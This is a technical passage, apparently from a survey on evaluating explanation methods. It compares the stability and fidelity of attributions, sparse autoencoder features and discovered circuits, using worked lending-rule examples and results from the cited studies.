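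Adding scores within a phrase is reasonable for SHAP values and integrated gradients, which are designed to add up to a change in the output, but it makes less sense for ranks. Adding scores can also hide a real change in the explanation, for instance if importance moves from "not" to "like" while the total stays the same.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) computed SHAP values for BERT, an older language model, on a standard sentiment test. The stability score (higher is better) fell from 0.1097 for the original sentences to 0.0945 for the paraphrases. The difference was statistically significant with 200 samples (p = 0.021), and the score fell even when the predicted label stayed the same. The score for a second model, RoBERTa, fell similarly, from 0.1995 to 0.1792.

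These numbers are weaker evidence of discontinuity than they seem. The original sentences have their own score, so the score cannot be a comparison between each sentence and its paraphrase. It apparently measures how similar the explanations within a set are, and a set of paraphrases could score lower just because its vocabulary is more varied. A direct test would match the words of each sentence with those of its paraphrase, as in the example above.

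### Comparing reasons rather than words

For written rationales, DFKI lists standard text-similarity measures such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that two texts share, so their scores can be badly misleading. "Her savings are too low" and "She has not put enough money aside" share no words, although they give the same reason. "Her savings are too low" shares three of its five words with "Her debts are too high", which gives a different reason.

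A better method is to list possible reasons and record which of them each rationale mentions. A person can do this, or a second language model can, with a person checking a sample of its work. Suppose a model explains the same rejection ten times and mentions savings in eight of the rationales. With a paraphrased prompt, it mentions them in six out of ten. Chance could easily produce that difference, but 80 and 60 out of 100 would be strong evidence that the wording matters.

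Translating a problem also changes its wording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) gives a model the same reasoning problem in several languages and splits each response into a final answer and a series of steps. It measures agreement between the answers separately from agreement between the steps, since a model can reach the same answer through different steps. The similarity measure for steps must also be calibrated for each pair of languages. Otherwise, a lower similarity between English and Japanese than between English and French might come from the measure rather than the reasoning.

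There is little evidence on written rationales. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of measures that researchers had reported using on natural-language explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model produces its rationale by the same process as its answer, without special access to how it reached that answer. A rationale that stays the same however the input is paraphrased may therefore still be wrong about the model.

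### Internal features that switch off

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If they use the feature to explain the model's behaviour, it should also be active on other texts with the same meaning. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature active on one text is also active on a similar one, so higher is better.

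In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They tested 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored high on interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. So a feature that seems to mean "watermelon" may be inactive on many texts about watermelons.

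The new texts could have been at fault, so the team asked people to rate a sample without telling them where each text came from. The raters judged 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83 per cent of real examples. Anyone testing paraphrases could use a similar blind check. The activation test is looser than a paraphrase test, because texts can share a topic without sharing a meaning, as a sentence about the price of a watermelon and a recipe for watermelon sorbet do.

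Huang and colleagues used actual paraphrases and found one reason features switch off. Their autoencoders, trained on GPT-2 small, score every feature and keep only the k highest. The table shows what happened to rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs) as k increased.

| Features kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
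| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Whether a paraphrase switches off a feature depends mainly on how close the feature's score is to the cutoff. The size of the dictionary made little difference. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.50. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by 0.02 and raises the third by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second in the explanation. The gradient of the max function jumps similarly where its two inputs are equal. In Huang's data, paraphrases switched off 94 per cent of the features nearest the cutoff and 0.6 per cent of those furthest above it.

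Sensitivity also needs a baseline, because a feature that is active on most texts will usually be active on an unrelated text too. This makes the sensitivity of 0.96 or more for features active on at least half of all inputs less impressive. Among all active features, 69 per cent stayed active when the text was paraphrased, and the published figures imply that about 45 per cent were also active on a paraphrase of a different text.

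This baseline also matters for judging the team's remedy, a training penalty for features that fall below the cutoff on a paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. But among all active features, survival rose by about 6.5 percentage points for true paraphrases and 5.5 for unrelated ones, so much of the overall gain may come from features being more likely to stay active on any text. The penalty also made almost no difference on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B.

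Some features should switch off when a text is paraphrased. One of Huang's published paraphrases changes "a campaign rally" to "a rally", so a feature that responds to election campaigns could correctly become inactive. Other features may respond to particular words or grammatical forms, which a paraphrase changes on purpose.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context, or a frame that refers to the text, changed the set of active features more than two kinds of local edit did. Part of this effect is probably legitimate, since the added words have their own content. But a deliberate search can greatly alter the active features with much smaller changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) showed this by replacing single tokens in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

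### Finding the same circuit twice

A circuit usually explains how a model performs a task, not how it answers one prompt. A common test task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences like "After Ann and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Ann".

Most of the experiments below use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It pairs each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. For every connection between two components, called an edge, it estimates how much the output would change if that edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. The tester averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects as the circuit. To compare two circuits, she divides the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one.

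Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 40 edges from each of two samples of prompts, and the circuits share 30 edges. Together they contain 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 different edges, so the overlap is 30/50 = 0.60. When she instead compares a sample of the original prompts with a second sample that she has paraphrased, the two 40-edge circuits share 28 edges, an overlap of 28/52 = 0.54. So 10 of the 40 edges change because she drew different prompts, and only two more change when she also paraphrases them. Without the first comparison, she might attribute all 12 changes to the wording. She should repeat both comparisons with many samples, since a difference of two edges could be chance.

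In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran both kinds of comparison on three small models. To measure the effect of sampling, they redrew the prompts 100 times with replacement, so each new sample repeated some prompts and left others out. The table gives the average overlap for each model-task pair they tested both ways. In the Greater-Than task, the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt.

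| Model and task | Resampled prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The average overlap was 0.43 after resampling and 0.80 after paraphrasing, so the choice of prompts mattered more than their wording. The comparison may not be entirely fair on the indirect-object task, where the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different output from the full model on 66 per cent of inputs after resampling but on only 16 per cent after paraphrasing. Redrawing the same prompts is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way. On Greater-Than, the error rates were similar and paraphrasing still gave the higher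 overlap.

The method's settings can matter even more. For the Instruct model on Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.09. The low overlap is partly due to the difference in size, because circuits of these sizes can overlap by at most 10/28 = 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the overlap averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a strict standard for small circuits. Some of their circuits had only six edges, and replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 5/7, or about 0.71. In a circuit of 40 edges, replacing one lowers it only to 0.95.

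### When different wordings use different circuits

The high overlap under paraphrase conflicts with a finding by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a task where GPT-2 small has to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks, including indirect object identification, and in a second model.

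Averaging across prompts probably explains much of the conflict. Méloux and colleagues looked for one circuit per set of prompts, and such a circuit can contain parts of several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduced, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than an empty circuit.

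| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although the model handles them differently. Ninety-eight per cent of the circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit found from many wordings could likewise look stable because it combines the mechanisms for all of them. A tester should therefore find a circuit for each template before averaging over them.

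Low overlap does not prove that two circuits work differently, either. Rai and colleagues also made variants of single tasks, some with different syntax and others with more people or different kinds of names, and checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. They counted a circuit as failing only if the score dropped by more than the variation from resampling.

| Result | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
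|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of them does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap did not distinguish pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts from pairs in which only one did. *Query Circuits* (2025) found cases in which the circuit from a paraphrase reproduced the model's performance on the original question but the original question's own circuit did not. The tester should run each circuit on the other set of prompts as well as count shared edges.

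The result also depends on how finely a researcher describes the circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found that models reuse the same components for the indirect-object task in different languages, but the signals passing between those components are often specific to one language. A researcher would therefore find these circuits more stable across languages if she compared their components than if she compared their signals.

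Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the choice of unit affects the overlap between circuits, using five models and six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. For each prompt, they took the top 10 per cent of units as its circuit and calculated the share of these units that also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts for that task. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the units were whole components and 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons.

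The component circuits were consistent largely because they were much the same for every task. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and another discovery method found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. A tester who finds a high overlap between paraphrases should also compute the circuit for an unrelated task. If that circuit overlaps just as much, the method is returning general-purpose components whatever the prompt.

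## Checking that a stable explanation still follows the model

A method that returns the same general-purpose circuit for every prompt is stable, but the user learns nothing from it about any particular prompt. The extreme case is a constant explanation, such as (0.5, 0.5) for every applicant. Yeh and colleagues noted that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity. Its local Lipschitz value and average change are 0 too. Choosing another radius or distance doesn't help, because all these scores measure only how much the explanation changes.

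A developer can exploit this less conspicuously by mixing nine parts of the constant with one part of the gradient. Under the lending rule max(x₁, x₂), applicants with more income than savings get (0.55, 0.45), and the others get (0.45, 0.55). For the applicant at (0.52, 0.48), max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.05 falls from the gradient's 1.41 to 0.14, which is half of SmoothGrad's 0.28. But an applicant at (0.90, 0.10) also gets (0.55, 0.45), which gives savings a weight of 0.45 even though another 0.1 of savings would not raise her score.

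### Why an explanation changed

Yeh et al. also object that some explanations have to change because the model responds differently. A tester who sees an explanation change therefore needs to know the cause.

An explanation may change because the model's reasoning has changed, as when our applicant crosses the diagonal of the max rule and the gradient correctly jumps. Responsiveness is the property of changing in such cases, and a constant explanation lacks it.

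An explanation may also change because the method is erratic. The linear lender 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ uses the same coefficients for every applicant, so if LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.55 for one applicant and 0.65 for her neighbour, the difference comes from LIME. Repeated runs on one input can reveal random errors of this kind, but not errors that are the same every time, such as the jump that min-max scaling introduces into SmoothGrad.

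Finally, the model may be erratic. Yeh and colleagues give an example that works as a lending rule if the amounts are in thousands of dollars. Over large changes, the score follows the average of income and savings, but it climbs in steps. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 11.9 scores 16. Raising her savings adds nothing until they reach 12, then raises the score one for one up to 13, adds nothing up to 14, and so on. The gradient with respect to income and savings is (1, 0) at savings of 11.9 and (0, 1) at 12.1. Both are accurate, but neither would help her work out that another 4 of savings would raise her score by 2.

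Whether an explanation should include such steps depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between debugging and understanding. By that distinction, a developer checking the stepped lending rule needs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while an applicant planning a year of saving is better off with (0.5, 0.5).

User research cited in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this distinction. People auditing models did better with faithful explanations, while people answering "what if" questions did better with stable ones.

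### Measuring fidelity with infidelity

To find out whether an explanation follows the model, a tester can use it to predict what the model will do. Yeh and colleagues call the average squared error of these predictions infidelity:

infidelity = average of ( I · e(f, x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I is a change subtracted from the input, and the tester averages over many such changes. The product I · e(f, x) multiplies each feature's change by its importance score and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the explanation predicts. The part in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better, and 0 means every prediction was right.

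The formula suits explanations that give a rate per unit, such as the gradient. For a method that multiplies by the input, the tester measures each removal as a share of the feature instead of an amount. DFKI lists several related measures. Some of them correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones instead of averaging the squared errors, so they don't penalize an explanation whose scores are all twice as large as they should be.

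For the applicant at (0.52, 0.48), the gradient of the max function is (1, 0) and SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 returns (0.61, 0.39). The table shows what each explanation predicts when her savings rise.

| Rise in savings | Actual rise in score | Gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.039 |

The gradient is exactly right for the small rise, while SmoothGrad is slightly wrong. With the large rise, savings overtake income and SmoothGrad comes closer. The two methods are equally wrong for a rise of about 0.05, so which is more faithful depends on the size of the change the applicant is considering.

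The direction of the change also matters. If her savings fall by 0.10, her score stays the same, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts a drop of 0.039. A fair test therefore includes changes in every direction. The next table uses random Gaussian changes to both features and gives the square root of the infidelity, which is the typical error in the predicted score.

| Explanation | (0.52, 0.48), changes of 0.01 | (0.52, 0.48), changes of 0.1 | (0.90, 0.10), changes of 0.1 |
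|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0003 | 0.079 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0070 | 0.059 | 0.071 |

With changes of 0.1, the constant explanation does almost as well as SmoothGrad for the applicant near the crease. It does badly for the applicant at (0.90, 0.10), where the other two methods are almost perfect. A tester who measured infidelity only for applicants near the crease could miss the problem.

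SmoothGrad scores best in the middle column for a mathematical reason. Yeh's team derive the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity for any given set of changes. If the changes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, their formula reduces to SmoothGrad with noise σ. This follows from Stein's lemma, a standard result that the average of noise × f(x + noise) equals σ² times the average gradient. A tiny change to one feature at a time instead favours the gradient, and switching off random groups of features, with suitable probabilities, favours Shapley values. A tester can therefore make almost any of these methods look the most faithful by choosing the changes to suit it.

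Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 47 per cent of the time with the gradient, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad and 53 per cent with integrated gradients, which is no better than chance. With the explanation that minimizes infidelity, they were right 88 per cent of the time. That explanation had an advantage, because the team had defined infidelity by removing one half of the picture or the other, which closely matches the question the participants had to answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fidelity measure is useful when it matches the user's question, but weaker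 evidence that infidelity is useful in general.

### Does smoothing make explanations less faithful?

Smoothing reliably makes explanations more stable near creases. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes them less faithful.

Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both properties. The table gives averages over 50 images per dataset, and lower values are better in every column. The first two rows show gradient and integrated gradients without multiplying by the input.

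| Data and method | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
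| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Infidelity fell by about half on the digits but hardly at all on ImageNet's large photographs, so those results mostly show that smoothing did no harm. Heavier smoothing of the digit explanations kept lowering max-sensitivity, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

The max function helps explain why smoothing can improve fidelity. Take two applicants on either side of the diagonal, at (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501), and raise the savings of each by 0.1. Their scores rise by 0.098 and 0.100. The gradient predicts a rise of 0 for the first applicant and 0.1 for the second. Since the actual rises are nearly equal, predictions this far apart can't both be right. Yeh's team prove more generally that if an explanation changes much more between neighbours than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high somewhere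 nearby.

They also prove an upper limit for smoothed explanations:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

The average is over the noisy copies. C₁ is small if the model's response to changes varies little from copy to copy compared with the errors in the explanations at those copies. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if these errors largely cancel out. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5, smoothing cuts infidelity by at least 17 per cent. If C₁ is 0.25 or more, the denominator is zero or negative and the limit is useless. The theorem therefore guarantees that smoothing helps only when C₁ and C₂ are small enough.

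Tan and Tian (2023) argue in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more stable, whatever the model. They prove that SmoothGrad has this trade-off and support their theory with experiments on six methods and four types of network. Kiourti and colleagues similarly found that SmoothGrad ranked high on robustness but lowest on fidelity.

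Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of fidelity, because different measures can rate the same explanation of the same model differently. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to the distance from the gradient if the changes are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. The gradient then gets a perfect score, and smoothing can only make the score worse. Under Yeh's measure, SmoothGrad is the best possible explanation if the changes are Gaussian and the same size as the smoothing noise.

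Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, also define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed explanation. To measure stability under retraining, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their heatmaps for the same test images. Smoothing the plain gradient doubled the overlap between the two networks' 500 most important pixels from 0.061 to 0.122, and raised structural similarity from 0.163 to 0.227. As they increased the smoothing noise, the heatmaps moved steadily further from the unsmoothed ones.

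The gain in stability helps a scientist who doesn't want her conclusions to depend on one training run, although an overlap of 0.122 is still low. The loss of fidelity is less informative, because more smoothing generally moves a heatmap further from the unsmoothed version. In Ye and Farnia's theory, the upper limit on SmoothGrad's instability shrinks to zero as the noise grows, as one would expect of a method that ends up giving every input the same explanation.

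Tadesse's team found cases in which smoothing did not make explanations more stable. For the function x³, the gradient is 3x² and SmoothGrad returns 3x² + 3σ². Smoothing adds the same amount everywhere, so it moves every explanation away from the gradient without reducing the differences between explanations. For eˣ, smoothing multiplies the gradient by e^(σ²/2), or 1.65 if σ is 1, so the differences grow as well. Yeh's experiments would not have shown this growth, because they rescaled each explanation before scoring it.

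As an alternative to smoothing, Tadesse and colleagues choose the explanations that minimize a weighted sum of losses, one for each property. Suppose two neighbours have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). With fidelity and stability as the two properties, their explanations w₁ and w₂ minimize

‖w₁ − g₁‖² + ‖w₂ − g₂‖² + λ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

If λ is 0, the explanations are the gradients. If λ is 1, they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and as λ grows they both approach (0.5, 0.5). The user can see how much fidelity she gives up for stability, which is harder with SmoothGrad because more noise can have unexpected effects. But the method still defines fidelity as closeness to the gradient, so it has the limits of that definition.

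Other evidence for a trade-off also depends on the measure. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argues that a smoothed explanation describes a smoother stand-in for the network and is therefore less faithful to the original. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its smoothing technique slightly lowered some methods' scores on the usual fidelity measures but greatly raised their scores on versions of those measures designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations may pick up influences that disappear when a little noise is added. A user who is debugging the model may be looking for those influences.

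A tester should decide which changes matter to the user before choosing how much to smooth. If applicants ask what another $500 of savings would do, she should measure infidelity with changes of about that size.

Tan and Tian offer one way to avoid the conflict. They prove that the stability of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets stable explanations without extra work. Yeh's experiments, which compared an ordinary digit-recognition network with one trained on images altered to fool it, support this. The max-sensitivity of gradient times input fell from 2.32 in the ordinary network to 0.21 in the robust one, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of the fall in infidelity may be because the robust network's output changes less, which leaves less room for error. Training a robust model also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing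 one.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

The parameter randomization test checks whether an explanation responds to changes in the model's learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that an explanation can't help to debug a model unless it depends on the model's weights. They compare a trained network's explanations before and after randomizing its weights, and a large change is the desired result. One version of the test randomizes the layers cumulatively until no learned weights are left, and another randomizes only a single layer.

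For the linear lending model 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the gradient is (0.6, 0.4). If the weights are replaced with random values of −0.3 and 0.8, the gradient becomes (−0.3, 0.8), so it passes the test. A method that always returns (0.5, 0.5) fails because its explanation stays the same when the model changes.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo's team found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. In a companion test, the team trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what the images showed. Given a handwritten 0, most methods still produced much the same heatmap for this network as for a properly trained one. According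 to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed both tests.

The result can depend on how the tester compares heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, structural similarity and a measure based on the heatmap's edges, and these sometimes showed a clear difference between heatmaps that looked alike. In their version of the test, Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of a ResNet50 network. They computed the rank correlation between the explanations before and after, once with signed importance scores and once with absolute values.

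| Method | Signed scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with smoothing | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients with smoothing | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Explanation that minimizes infidelity | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Every method passed when the comparison used signed scores. Absolute values made the test stricter, and explanations from every method except the one that minimizes infidelity still looked fairly similar after randomization. This is some evidence that infidelity measures dependence on the model.

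However, the correlation can be high even when the explanations are correct. For an applicant at (0.90, 0.10), gradient times input on the linear lender gives (0.54, 0.04) with the original weights and (−0.27, 0.08) with the random ones. By absolute value, income ranks first both times because her income is so much larger than her savings. Both explanations are correct for their own model, but a tester who ignores the signs would see no change in the ranking. The same can happen with an image of a bright object on a dark background.

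*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues more broadly that the outcome depends on the data. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and their heatmaps will look alike. The paper therefore uses pictures that contain both a digit and a shape. It trains one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape, and compares their heatmaps with those of a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass this test, since they highlight the object that determines the label. This is a better test of responsiveness because the tester knows how the explanation should change, but it is easy to pass because a method can highlight the right object and still be wrong about which parts of it matter.

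Passing either version of the test does not prove fidelity. A method that returns random scores passes the original test, although it would do badly on stability. A method could even do well on both without describing the model. Suppose the software seeds a random number generator with the model's weights and returns the same random scores for every applicant. Its stability is perfect because the scores never change with the input, and it passes the original test because they change completely with the weights. Only a fidelity measure such as infidelity would show that the scores don't describe the model.

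### Comparing what moves the prediction with what moves the explanation

Sensitivity Consistency is a more gradual test of responsiveness. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Hanxiao Tan (2025) assumes that the features with the most effect on a prediction should also have the most effect on its explanation. The test divides an image into patches of about 50 pixels and generates 5,000 random masks, each hiding some of the patches. For each masked image, it records the change in the model's confidence and the rank correlation between the new explanation and the original. It combines these results into one list of how strongly each patch affects the prediction and another of how strongly each patch affects the explanation. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, so 1 is best. Random explanations, the baseline, should average about 0.

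For the max function and the applicant at (0.52, 0.48), hiding her savings by setting them to 0 changes neither her score nor the gradient. Hiding her income lowers her score to 0.48 and changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Income has the larger effect on both, so the gradient gets a perfect score.

On 1,000 handwritten digits, almost every method averaged more than 0.6. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.351. Grad-CAM scored 0.052, and layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 on the digits to −0.012, no better than a random explanation. Good results on simple images may therefore not carry over to harder ones. The networks also differed between the two datasets, so the images may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

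A second version of the test hides groups of weights instead of patches. On the digits, integrated gradients scored 0.32 and guided backpropagation scored 0.29, even though it had failed the original randomization test. On CIFAR-10, guided backpropagation's score fell by 0.27, to almost zero. A method can evidently depend on the weights in one network and hardly at all in another, so testers should use the network they intend to explain.

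The main objection to Sensitivity Consistency is that a correct explanation need not change when an important feature does. The gradient of the linear lending model is (0.6, 0.4) whatever the tester hides, so it describes the model perfectly but leaves no changes to rank. Masked images are also unrealistic, as Hanxiao Tan acknowledges, and the test takes a lot of computation. Using 5,000 masks for each of 1,000 images requires five million explanations per method, which is why the study left out LIME.

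In a user study, 21 people rated explanations of ImageNet predictions from 0 to 10. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did relatively well both with the users and on Sensitivity Consistency. This only weakly supports the measure, because people can judge whether a heatmap looks sensible but not whether the network uses the highlighted pixels.

### A procedure for testing stability and fidelity together

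Each of these tests has a blind spot, but a tester can combine them at reasonable cost.

1. **Measure stability and fidelity on the same cases.** She computes max-sensitivity or another stability score, and infidelity for changes of the size that users care about. She publishes both, along with the radius and the size of the changes. If she smooths the explanations, she repeats this for several noise levels and stops adding noise when infidelity starts to rise.

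2. **Include a constant baseline.** The best choice is the method's average explanation over many cases. This baseline always wins on stability, so the question is whether the real method beats it on infidelity. If not, the differences between one applicant's explanation and another's add nothing useful. That may be a fault of the method, but for the linear lender the constant (0.6, 0.4) is exactly right.

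3. **Run the parameter randomization test.** She compares both signed and absolute scores, and looks at some of the explanations. If the method fails, she tries it on inputs for which two trained models should give different explanations, such as pictures with two objects.

4. **Score the pairs whose prediction changed separately.** Suppose she makes 100 altered copies of an applicant. In 80 of them the decision stays the same and the explanation changes by 0.10 on average. In the other 20 the decision changes and the explanation changes by 0.90. The overall average of 0.26 describes neither group.

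For the 20 copies with a new decision, the size of the change in the explanation doesn't show whether the explanation still fits the model. For example, if the linear lender approves everyone above a cutoff, an applicant can cross it while the gradient of her score correctly stays at (0.6, 0.4). The tester should measure the infidelity of the original and new explanations, each on its own input and then on the other's. If each explanation predicts the model well only on its own input, the model's reasoning has changed and the explanation had to change too. If swapping them makes no difference to infidelity, the change in the explanation was unnecessary. The tester should also check a sample of the 80 copies with an unchanged decision, because the model's reasoning can change even when its output stays the same.
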